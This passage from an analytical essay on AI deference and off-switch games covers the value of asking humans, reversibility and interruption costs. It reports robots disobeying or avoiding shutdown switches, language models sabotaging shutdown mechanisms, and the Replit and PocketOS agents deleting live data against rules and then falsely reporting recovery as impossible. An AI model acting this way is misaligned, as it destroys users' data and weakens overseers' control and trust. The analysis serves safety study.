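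Bypassing the person does little harm if the robot has learned what they want, but it is dangerous if the robot has learned the wrong thing and is sure of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their model, which treats the person's decision as the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

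Whether a robot has any doubt can depend on how engineers build it. In the game that Benavoli and colleagues analyse, the person first sends the robot choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these to estimate the person's tastes, then decides whether to use a new recipe, keep the old one or defer to the person. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations with 30 slightly unreliable choices in each. A robot that computed only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred, but robots that tracked their uncertainty did, even when they used rough approximations.

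When a robot has no uncertainty, the variance in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula is zero, and only the negative term is left. If deferring has any drawback, the robot will then refuse to defer even to a perfectly rational person.

### Orders as advice

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that treats orders as advisory. At each step, the person orders an action. The robot uses all the orders so far to infer what the person wants and does what seems best, which may not be what the person ordered. If its model of the person is right, this robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It does better unless the person is perfectly rational, and this advantage comes entirely from disobeying some orders.

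The result can reverse when the robot's model is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated a person who cared about ten features of each action. A robot whose model was missing some of those features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, if a cleaning robot's model doesn't account for noise at night, an order to stop vacuuming at midnight looks like a mistake. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it should have been, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

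They also tested a partial safeguard. The robot obeys its first ten orders even if it disagrees with them, and checks whether its model can account for them. If the model can't, the robot keeps obeying. This improved the results when the model was missing features and didn't worsen them otherwise. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

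*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a fault that such a check might miss. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot computes +54 when the true value is −50. The robot has the right odds for everything the programmer told it to be uncertain about, but it assigns no probability to the sign being wrong.

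The faulty robot takes the risky option whatever the person says. In 5% of all cases this loses 50, which reduces the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative regardless of the person's orders. An off switch changes nothing if the robot treats a press as evidence, because it still calculates that it should continue.

Carey then makes the answer binding by programming the robot to shut down whenever the person tells it to. The person can now order the safe option and switch the robot off if it heads for the risky one. The nine working robots each yield 1 and the faulty one yields 0, for an average of 0.9. But if there is a route to the risky option that avoids the switch, the faulty robot takes it and the average is negative again.

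Two patches for this also fail. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even working robots shut down, so nothing gets done. Compensating the robot for what it expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch would leave it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the switch would leave it slightly better off. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, and which works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong.

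### Deference as a fixed rule

Carey's example of a faulty robot provides the main argument for having a robot defer without calculating whether it should. A shutdown command matters most when the robot's beliefs are wrong, and the robot would use those same beliefs to decide whether to obey.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, turns this into a design for an agent with five separate goals, in order of priority: wait for the person's decision, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid side effects and do the task. The goals' weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for failing to wait. Nayebi proves that the agent always waits when it can, however unreliable the person is.

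That proof guarantees that the person stays in control, but not that the result is good. Nayebi shows that an agent can meet the conditions for accepting correction and still do harm on average. To rule this out, he assumes that the person stops the agent whenever the information they have suggests that going ahead would be worse. Anthropic's testers fell far short of that. The fixed rule would also make the car wait for the toddler.

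The table can be used to weigh the losses from a fixed rule of always deferring against its gains. Suppose a robot reports a spread of 1, but its designers suspect that the correct figure is 2. If the person's noise is 1, always deferring loses 0.02 when the robot's figure is right and gains 0.32 when it is wrong. The fixed rule is then better if there is more than about a 6% chance that the robot is overconfident. With a noise of 3, that threshold rises to about 88%. The case for a fixed rule is therefore much stronger when the person is fairly reliable. Choosing the rule is still a value-of-information calculation, but the designers do it instead of the robot, using their own estimate of how often the robot is wrong.

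A narrower rule would let the agent decide when to ask but require it to obey any instruction to stop. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue for giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. With ordinary utilities, a large enough gain from finishing the task would always justify ignoring the instruction. They cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. Most of them were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which models are supposed to give priority.

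Under the narrower rule, the agent doesn't have to ask about everything, so the toddler's car could drive on without offering a switch. But an agent that must obey a "no" and expects it to be mistaken has a reason to avoid asking, or to act before anybody can object. Carey's robot does much the same when it avoids the switch. Nayebi's second goal forbids damaging the switch, but the narrower rule would also require somebody other than the agent to decide which actions the agent may never take without asking.

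## An irreversible deletion, and the value of waiting

Deleting a live database is an obvious candidate for a list of actions an agent may never take without asking. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted one despite its user's ban on changes. The agent then wrongly told the user that nobody could restore the data.

### What happened at Replit

The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He had spent about nine days building an app with Replit's agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent changes to the live system. The agent also had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

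Lemkin said he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this". His company, SaaStr, published an account that links those warnings to the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes the remark after describing a different fault, a 4,000-record database of fictional people. There is therefore more doubt about what the warnings referred to than about whether a freeze was in force.

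After the deletion, the agent claimed that Replit's rollback function, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, couldn't restore the database. On 19 July, Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. Fortune says he recovered the data manually, but SFist (2025) says that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup and attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination", a language model's tendency to state false things fluently. As The Stack points out, Replit's quick-start guide already said that a rollback covers database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks.

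Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, and The Stack notes that he never published his full prompts. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent's explanation, that it "panicked" when database queries came back empty, is much weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason influenced the action.

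SaaStr mainly blames the app's use of a single database for both testing and live data. Replit then began separating the two, and according to its current documentation, changes made during development no longer directly modify live data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that Lemkin was to receive compensation.

### Reversibility as an expected loss

The opening example assumed that a harmful command loses 100 points and that nobody can undo the harm. With some chance of undoing it, the expected loss from a harmful command becomes

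chance of undoing × cost of undoing + (1 − chance of undoing) × full loss.

If recovery always works once somebody notices the harm in time, the chance of undoing the harm is the chance that somebody does. If recovery can fail, the agent has to multiply that chance by the chance that recovery works. The stakes below are again assumptions, not estimates of what Lemkin stood to lose.

Suppose undoing the harm costs 2 and has a 90% chance of success. The expected loss falls from 100 to

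0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8.

The adviser still catches 80% of harmful commands and approves 95% of harmless ones. Stopping after a rejection now saves an average of 0.05 × 0.80 × 11.8 = 0.472 per command, but gives up 0.475 on harmless commands that the adviser wrongly rejects. Because stopping gives up more than it saves, the question is now worth nothing, down from 3.525. The break-even loss is 11.875, slightly above the 11.8 here.

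| Chance of undoing the harm | Expected loss from a harmful command | Act without asking | Ask and follow the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4.5 | 8.025 | 3.525 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 6.95 | 8.515 | 1.565 |
| 0.8 | 21.6 | 8.42 | 8.809 | 0.389 |
| 0.9 | 11.8 | 8.91 | 8.907 | 0 |

An agent can also change the first column. If it can save a copy of the data before running the command, and this raises the chance of undoing the harm from 0 to 90%, the value of acting without asking rises from 4.5 to 8.91. The copy is worth 4.41, more than the person's answer, and saving it doesn't interrupt anybody.

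Several recent papers classify agents' actions by how reversible they are. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from its effects on the outside world, which are only partly reversible. It also counts actions as irreversible if they are merely too expensive to undo. *POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree and works out the recovery steps before a person approves the action. These steps seem more useful than a label, because the reviewer can check whether they would work.

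### How an agent can misjudge reversibility

If an agent believes the chance of undoing a deletion is 90% when it is really 50%, it skips a question worth about 1.57. If it makes the opposite mistake, it asks an unnecessary question and loses little more than the query cost. Overestimating reversibility is therefore the worse mistake unless the person's time is especially valuable.

A common way to overestimate the chance of recovery is to count on a backup that the same mistake would destroy. In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor deleted a storage volume belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that the latest backups were on the same volume and were deleted with it. The founder said he hadn't known they were stored there. The value of waiting depends on the chance of recovery if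 the command turns out to be harmful, which here was much lower than the chance that a backup existed.

PocketOS got its data back because the cloud provider, Railway, managed to recover it. Railway had a 48-hour delayed-delete feature, but Tom's Hardware reports that deletions sent through its programming interface had bypassed it and taken effect immediately. The same deletion could therefore be reversible by one route and not by another. In controlled experiments with files, databases and browsers, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) similarly found that whether recovery worked depended on what state the system had saved, what changed afterwards and which recovery route was used.

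Delaying a deletion also helps only if somebody notices before the delay runs out. In a Railway support thread, *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, a customer asked for a live client's database back after deleting the project in May 2026. An employee replied that the project could not be recovered because the 48-hour window for restoring it had closed.

Agents can make such delays more likely by not mentioning what they did. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools showed them only part of the relevant information. In one condition, four of 13 agents took the action 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the user could undo it. In another, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A reversible action may therefore stay in place because nobody knows it happened.

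Recovery can also be partial. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes an agent running Claude Opus 5 that mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only some of the data. If the best available recovery still leaves a loss of 20, the total loss after undoing in the example is 22 instead of 2. Even with a 90% chance of recovery, the expected loss is then 29.8 and the person's answer is worth about 0.72.

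The Replit agent made the reverse mistake by calling a recoverable deletion permanent. Once the data is gone, that can be just as harmful. Suppose a rollback would work 90% of the time, but half of users believe the agent and never try it. The chance of undoing the deletion falls to 45%, and the expected loss rises from 11.8 to 55.9. SaaStr says the false claim nearly prevented the recovery, and Lemkin told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged the claim.

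An agent can reduce these errors by testing the backup first. Suppose the backup has a 50% chance of being useless and otherwise has a 90% chance of undoing the harm. If asking the person lowers the payoff by 1, the best plan without a test is to ask, which has an expected value of 7.47. With a test, the agent can act when the backup works and ask when it doesn't. This raises the expected value to 7.97, so the test is worth about 0.5. In a myopic calculation, the test's value is zero, because an agent that had to decide immediately after the test would run the command whatever the result.

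### The value of keeping a choice open

Sometimes an agent can learn more just by waiting. Suppose a test tomorrow will show with certainty whether the command is harmful, and the delay subtracts 1 point whatever the result. Waiting then has an expected value of 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. That is more than the 8.025 from asking today, even with nothing subtracted for the person's time, and more than the 4.5 from acting now.

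The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced what is now called quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open when evidence will arrive. They considered the development of wild land, which can be postponed but not reversed. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose irreversible options too often, even if they don't mind risk.

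The calculation compares two versions of waiting:

1. Work out what waiting is worth if nothing new will be learned. In the example, the agent would run the command tomorrow anyway, for 4.5 − 1 = 3.5.
2. Work out what waiting is worth if the truth will be known before the agent has to choose, which is 8.5.
3. Subtract the first from the second. The quasi-option value is 5.

This equals the value of perfect information because the test is always right. It can't be negative, because free information never lowers the expected value of the best choice.

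A positive quasi-option value doesn't by itself mean that the agent should wait. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates it from the net gain from postponing, a measure from investment theory. The net gain here is 8.5 − 4.5 = 4. If the delay reduced the value of waiting by 6 instead of 1, the quasi-option value would still be 5, but waiting would be worth only 3.5, so the agent should act now. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) makes a related distinction between option value and the value of information in the whole decision. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) explains that option value is the value of information conditional on not having acted yet. It can therefore be positive even when acting immediately is best and information is worth nothing overall.

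Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the resulting rule that investors should commit to an irreversible project only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the calculation with a partly hypothetical decision about developing the habitat of a wild relative of corn in Mexico. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation. But plant research might reveal a valuable new crop, which gave preservation an option value of $0.328 billion. Immediate development was justified only if its current benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion.

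Waiting helps only if new evidence arrives. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If no test is coming, waiting a day loses 1 point and gains nothing. Irreversibility also matters, since an agent that can easily undo a command may as well run it now. In the example, waiting for the test is better than acting now only if the chance of undoing the harm is below about 82%.

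The agent can also ask today, run the command if the person approves, and wait for the test if they object. At a delay cost of 2, this is worth 8.325 before the query cost, compared with 7.5 for always waiting and 8.025 for treating every rejection as final. Waiting after a rejection is better than treating it as final because the agent can still run harmless commands that the person wrongly rejected.

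Sometimes only acting produces the evidence. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of exploratory drilling, which may be the only way to find out whether an offshore site contains enough oil. The prospect of learning then strengthens the argument for acting now, and it matters how much one has to do to learn. An agent could try a deletion on 1% of the records. If the trial reliably reveals whether the deletion is harmful, and loses 1 point when it is, this plan is worth 9.5 − 0.05 × 1 = 9.45. If the agent had to delete more than 20% of the records to learn the same thing, waiting for tomorrow's test would be better.

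### When delay is itself irreversible

Waiting is useful only if the agent can still act afterwards. If the command has to run before midnight and the test arrives tomorrow, waiting for the test loses the 4.5 from acting now. Asking is still worth 3.525 if the person can answer before the deadline.

Spreading damage is harder to deal with because doing nothing no longer leaves things as they were. Suppose a faulty program is overwriting customer records, the command would stop it, and leaving it alone loses 20 points. The agent needs to be only about 73% confident before acting, instead of 91%. The person's answer is worth 1.775 points instead of 3.525, because holding off after a "no" now loses 20 points. If leaving the program alone would lose more than about 40 points, the answer is worth nothing, because the agent should run the command even after a "no".

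In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, Arrow and Fisher say that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which one then weighs against the costs as usual. An irreversible action can therefore still be justified. An agent should treat delay the same way when its effects are irreversible, and subtract what the delay will destroy from the value of waiting.

The agent often has a third option that limits the damage and is easy to reverse, such as pausing the faulty program or cutting its access to the database. If that stops the losses with little harm of its own, the agent should do it first and then ask about the permanent repair.

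### What to do if nobody replies

If the person is asleep, their silence is not evidence about the command, so the agent's confidence should stay at 95%. With the original numbers, an agent that can't wait any longer should go ahead, which has an expected value of 4.5. If the agent always treats silence as a "no", asking has an expected value of 8.025 times the probability of a reply. When that probability is below about 56%, the agent would do better to go ahead without asking, even if asking carried no penalty.

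But 95% isn't far above the break-even of 91%. A slightly overconfident agent would do harm on average by going ahead, and it couldn't undo the deletion. When there is no deadline and waiting does little harm, it makes sense for an agent that gets no reply to keep waiting and work on something else.

How long to wait depends on how likely a reply is. If there is a 25% chance of a reply in the next hour, waiting for it is worth 0.25 × 3.525, or about 0.88, and the agent should wait if an hour's delay would lose less than that. It should repeat the calculation each hour, since somebody who hasn't answered by the evening may not answer until morning. If the calculation looks only an hour ahead, the agent can give up too early. At 6 a.m., for example, the chance of a reply within the hour may be close to zero, even though the person reliably wakes up at 7.

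Silence can also be evidence of what the person thinks. People who object strongly may answer at once, which would make silence mildly reassuring, or they may put off a request that looks complicated and risky. Unless somebody has measured which is more common, the agent shouldn't count silence as approval. It is better to have the person choose a deadline beforehand, along with what the agent should do if they can't be reached by then.

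### Always asking before an irreversible action

A simpler policy is to require approval for every irreversible action, regardless of the calculation's result. Based on its own case, SaaStr called for mandatory human approval of destructive actions.

The best argument from the calculation against such a rule is that many irreversible actions are trivial or almost certainly harmless. Nobody can unsend an ordinary email, yet few people would want to approve each one. When the agent is 99.9% confident, the adviser's answer has no value as advice, and if the answer is binding, wrong rejections lose about 0.42 per question, before counting the query cost or approval fatigue. A strict rule would also leave the faulty program running while the agent waited for somebody to wake up.

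The best argument for the rule, as in the off-switch game, is that the agent's own estimates may be wrong. Suppose an agent reports a 90% chance of undoing a deletion. Usually it is right, but sometimes the backup is on the same volume and recovery is impossible. With the original adviser and a query cost of 0.1, always asking is better if the agent is wrong in this way more than about 3% of the time. That threshold rises to about 51% with Anthropic's average tester and the 97% pass rate assumed earlier, so the rule's value depends on how much attention people give to its prompts.

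Those prompts needn't be frequent. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that sorts tool calls into five reversibility classes and asks for approval according to fixed rules. They ran it on 2,158 recorded agent sessions. In 29 of these, an attack had succeeded and they could trace the action responsible. The guard stopped that action for approval in all 29 sessions, while a simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing did so in 18. Across 1,209 harmless sessions, the guard added nine approval requests, few enough that reviewers could give each one proper attention.

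With a fixed rule, someone still has to decide which actions are irreversible. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, the draft labels differed from the tools' own annotations for 118 of 481 comparable tools. When a reviewer with AI assistance rated 148 tools, only 75 of the ratings matched the registry. But people can make that decision in advance, when they aren't trying to finish a task, and can test whether a backup restores.

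*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested a fixed gate on agents that had done correct work and were then falsely accused of error. The gate blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed a second time. It cut the over-correction rate from 41.89% to 11.91%. A written instruction to find such evidence first did nearly as well, at 13.15%. Because the user was wrong in these tests, requiring evidence was probably safer than relying on approval alone.

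Written instructions were much less effective at Replit and PocketOS. Lemkin complained that there was no way to enforce a code freeze, so his freeze was only a request to the agent. Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* quotes the PocketOS agent's rules as banning irreversible git commands, which manage versions of code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. The rule didn't literally cover deleting a storage volume, though its purpose was clear enough. The agent deleted the volume using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The founder had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

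Neither incident is therefore evidence against a rule that the system enforces. Under such a rule, the agent would have no credentials that can delete live data, and the command would run only after a person approved it through a separate channel. Delayed deletion is often better where it is available. If a 48-hour delay gives a 90% chance of undoing the harm, deleting without asking is worth 8.91 in the example, compared with 8.025 for asking about a deletion that takes effect immediately. No such delay can recall a secret the agent has already published, so mandatory approval makes the most sense for actions like publishing.

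## What a question costs when one person answers many agents

Approving an action such as publishing takes little of a person's time if one agent asks now and then. It takes much more if the same person oversees twenty agents. The query cost then has four parts:

- the interruption, including the time the person needs to get back to what they were doing
- the time the person spends answering
- the delay to the agent's own task while it waits
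- the delay to other agents, whose questions the person can't answer in the meantime.

So far, a single number has stood for the query cost, and the delay to other agents has played no part.

### Searching, asking or doing other work

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models these parts separately. In its running example, a manager gives several agents one purchase each, and an agent doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. The manager knows, but records of earlier orders may also contain the answer. In each period, the agent can search those records or do work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as comparing prices. It can also send the manager a question and keep working while it waits. If it then finds the answer itself, it withdraws the question.

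The model charges a small search cost for each search. Four other quantities determine what a question costs:

- The submission fee represents the interruption and falls due when the agent sends the question.
- The answer fee represents the person's time and falls due only if they answer.
- The waiting cost builds up in every period until the task is complete.
- Availability is the chance that the person is free in a given period. A person who is free answers at most one question per period.

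The person is always right in this model, which therefore covers timing and crowding but not reliability.

### When to ask, and when to stop searching

When the agent has no other work left, it can only search, ask or wait. Wang and colleagues prove that its best policy in this case depends only on how many searches have failed. One threshold determines when it should ask, and another when it should stop searching while it waits for a reply.

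Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. In the paper's example, the records have a 60% chance of containing the answer, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second search's chance of success is 0.15 / 0.70, or about 21%, by Bayes' rule.

The search cost is 0.1, the waiting cost and the answer fee are both 1, and availability is 0.5. If the agent has already asked and the person is unavailable, it should search again when

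chance of success × (answer fee + waiting cost ÷ availability) > search cost.

The part in brackets is what a successful search saves: the answer fee of 1 and an average wait of two periods, or 3 in total. Working through Wang and colleagues' formulas gives this table:

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Expected saving from searching after asking | Highest submission fee at which to ask now |
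|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.64 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.41 | 5.96 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.24 | 11.72 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.13 | 23.00 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.07 | 46.13 |
| 6 | 1% | 0.03 | 93.07 |

An agent that has asked should keep searching until five searches have failed, at which point the expected saving drops below 0.1. An agent that hasn't asked should ask at once if the submission fee is 1.5, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

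The submission fee matters only before the agent asks, when a successful search also saves the fee. Once the agent has sent the question, finding the answer can't undo the interruption. With a fee of 60, the agent should therefore search a sixth time to try to avoid asking, whereas it should stop at five if the question is already waiting. With a fee of 1.5, it should ask first and then search, which reduces its expected remaining cost from 3 to about 2.48.

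An agent may do better to ask sooner if it has other work. Suppose the costs are the same, the submission fee is 1, the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and one search settles whether they do. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, so the person has to answer half the time. An agent with one period of work left should ask immediately, because it can do that work while the person answers, whereas searching would delay the work. It searches only if the person is unavailable, and the person answers 75% of the time.

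That policy depends on the agent being able to withdraw a question. If the agent had to stop searching once it asked, it would do better to search first, and its expected cost would rise from 3.55 to 3.60. So asking fewer questions doesn't always make better use of the person's attention.

### Which question to answer first

If no search can succeed and the agents have no other work, the person should answer the question with the highest waiting cost first. For example, suppose two tasks have waiting costs of 4 and 1, and availability is 0.5. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds 2 to the total cost. Wang and colleagues call this added cost the pairwise price of shared attention, and in this simple case it equals the lower waiting cost divided by availability.

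The order is harder to choose when agents can still search. Wang and colleagues give an example with a person who is always available:

| Task | Waiting cost | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A first, for a total cost of 6.100 compared with 6.135. When C joins them, the person should answer B first, for a total cost of 7.360 compared with 7.650. A can search in the meantime and will probably find its answer, which leaves the person free for C. Scoring each task separately therefore cannot give the right order in both cases. But in 3,942 random sets of three tasks, adding the third reversed the order of the other two in only 2% and changed the best decision in only 0.8%.

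Wang and colleagues' method, the Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP), estimates the future cost of a set of tasks. It adds up what each task would cost if it had its own person, then adds the price for every pair. In each period, it picks the combination of questions, searches and work with the lowest estimated total. They compared it with other rules on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks:

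| Rule | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from using PCP instead |
|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | – |
| Same calculation without the pairwise price | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

With so few tasks, nearly all the improvement over the simple rules comes from weighing a search against a question, which each agent can do without considering the others. The pairwise price matters more as the number of tasks grows. In larger simulations, it saved an average of 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

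The researchers also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out the purchasing tasks, with a script playing the person. When the person was available a quarter of the time and a search cost 1.5, PCP saved an average of 11.2% compared with leaving out the pairwise price. Without that price, the agents never searched, because a search had only a 24% chance of success. With PCP, they did search, because a successful search also frees the person to help another agent. The average comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the saving varied widely between them, but the model predicted a similar saving of 9.4%. At the same search cost, PCP saved nothing when the person was always available.

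PCP also needs an accurate estimate of availability. When the estimate was 0.2 too low, PCP did slightly worse on average than the version without the pairwise price.

### One agent should ask, but twenty shouldn't

Suppose twenty agents each want to run a command like the one in the opening example, where the person's answer is worth 3.525. All their questions arrive at once, and the person answers one per minute. Assume that each question costs 1 for the interruption and the answer together, and that each minute of waiting costs an agent 0.4.

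An agent with the person to itself should ask, since it gains 3.525 − 1 − 0.4 = 2.125. If all twenty ask, the answers are worth 70.5 in total. But the interruptions and answers cost 20, and the waiting costs

0.4 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 84.

The agents would lose 33.5 between them compared with running their commands without asking.

Each additional question adds one minute of delay for one agent, at a cost of 0.4, for every question already in the queue. With five others asking, a question costs 1.4 + 5 × 0.4 = 3.4, just below the value of the answer. With six others, it costs 3.8, which is more than the answer is worth. Six agents should therefore ask, for a combined gain of 6.75, and the other fourteen should go ahead without asking.

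All twenty questions would be worth asking if they never overlapped, so the problem is crowding rather than the number of agents. It also helps if the person answers several questions in one sitting. If the interruption accounts for 0.6 of the 1 and happens only once, seven agents should ask. But later answers would be worth less if the person became less careful after many prompts, as Anthropic's testers did.

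### Measuring the cost of an interruption

In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible (2003) used office workers' activity to estimate the cost of interrupting them. They filmed three people for five hours each and recorded their computer activity, calendars, head position and any conversation nearby. The participants then watched the video and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. They could also state how many dollars they would pay to avoid a phone call or an on-screen alert in each of these states. The expected cost of an interruption is the average of those dollar amounts, weighted by the probability of each state.

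For two of the three people, the researchers tested a model trained on that person's own recordings. It identified the right state 73% of the time for one and 64% for the other, while always guessing the most common state would have been right 53% and 37% of the time. These results may be too optimistic, because the researchers cut the recordings into two-second pieces and picked the test pieces at random, so many would have come from within seconds of a training piece. Each person's model was right only about 30% of the time on the other person, which was worse than always guessing the most common state.

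*BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) collected the ratings during normal work, using pop-ups that occasionally asked four colleagues whether they were busy. After several weeks, the models predicted the answers with 70–87% accuracy. One participant put the cost of an interruption at one dollar when busy and nothing when free. If the model gives a 70% chance that this person is busy, the expected cost of interrupting them is 70 cents. The pop-ups used to estimate this cost were themselves somewhat annoying to participants.

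Dollar values like these are what people say they would pay, not what they have paid. Iqbal and Bailey (2006), in *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, instead measured how long people took to resume their task after an interruption. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how much of the user's attention an agent can use on each task and includes people's judgments of how burdensome the agent's questions are.

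### Who is willing to help a robot

An interruption may produce no answer. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) measured how often people help a robot in a virtual office. Each of 140 online participants played an IT worker with jobs to finish, while a mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. The researchers varied how much time participants had and how often the robot asked, from 20% of encounters to all of them.

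Over 1,260 requests, people led the robot to the right room 29.3% of the time. They ignored it 45.3% of the time and clicked "can't help" 21.3% of the time. The researchers' fitted model implies these chances of help from an average person:

| The person's situation | Robot asks at 20% of encounters | Robot asks every time |
|---|---|---|
| Free time | 49% | 49% |
| Barely enough time to help and finish the job | 24% | 11% |
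| Barely enough time to finish the job | 7% | under 1% |

Individuals differed just as much in how often they helped. During free time, somebody one standard deviation more helpful than average would help about 92% of the time, compared with about 8% for somebody one standard deviation less helpful than average.

The robot scored 1 for reaching the right room and lost 0.2 for each request. Without help, it guessed among 31 rooms. If the robot considers only the next request, asking is worthwhile when the chance of getting help is above about 21%. It should ask an average person who has free time, but not one who is rushing to finish a job.

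In a second study with 100 people, a robot that considered both the individual and the situation scored an average of 2.74. A robot that ignored the individual scored 1.87, and one that ignored the situation scored 1.80. The first robot also asked less often (7.8 times, compared with 9.6 and 10.4), and much of its lead comes from the 0.2 penalty for each question. It reached 4.29 correct rooms, compared with 3.80 and 3.88, but those differences could be due to chance.

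### Which figures are measured

Nanavati and colleagues measured willingness to help but chose the penalty of 0.2, after simulations showed that it made the robot ask a moderate number of questions. Other studies mix measured and assumed figures too:

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Time to resume a task (Iqbal and Bailey) | Measured |
| Chance of help (Nanavati and colleagues) | Measured in a virtual office |
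| Decision times of 16 and 33 seconds per prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | Measured |
| Busyness and dollar values (Horvitz and colleagues) | Reported by users |
| Penalty of 0.2 per request (Nanavati and colleagues) | Stipulated |
| Fees, waiting costs and availability (Wang and colleagues) | Stipulated |
| Penalty per question (Dong and colleagues) | Stipulated |
| Query cost of 3 retries (Pathak and Krishna) | Stipulated |

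None of these studies measures every part of the query cost in the same units as the task's outcome, but a rough estimate may still be enough. In Wang and colleagues' example, an agent that hasn't searched yet should ask immediately at any submission fee up to 1.6, so the decision is the same whether the true fee is 0.5 or 1.5.

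## Planning ahead for whom to ask, and second opinions

Some questions are worth asking only because of what the agent can do after it hears the answer, such as asking someone else. A myopic calculation assumes the agent acts after one answer, so it can assign such a question a value of zero. It also does not account for the agent sometimes being able to choose where to be when it needs help.

### Two advisers who are useless separately

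If a harmful command in the opening example loses 20 points instead of 100, acting without asking is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, and the agent should act whenever it is more than two-thirds sure that the command is harmless. Each adviser has a catch rate of 0.80 and a pass rate of 0.90.

If one adviser rejects the command, the agent's confidence falls from 95% to 70%. That is still above the two-thirds threshold for running it, so a single adviser's answer wouldn't change the decision and has no value.

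If a second adviser has the same rates and makes mistakes independently of the first, both advisers will reject 95 harmless commands and 320 harmful ones out of 10,000. After two rejections, the agent's confidence that the command is harmless is 23%, so it should stop. Stopping avoids losing 320 × 20 points and gives up 95 × 10, a net gain of 5,450 points, or 0.545 per command.

If each question costs 0.2, the possible plans compare as follows:

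| Plan | Average number of questions | Gain before query costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask one adviser | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Ask both at once | 2 | 0.545 | 0.145 |
| Ask the second only if the first rejects | 1.135 | 0.545 | 0.318 |

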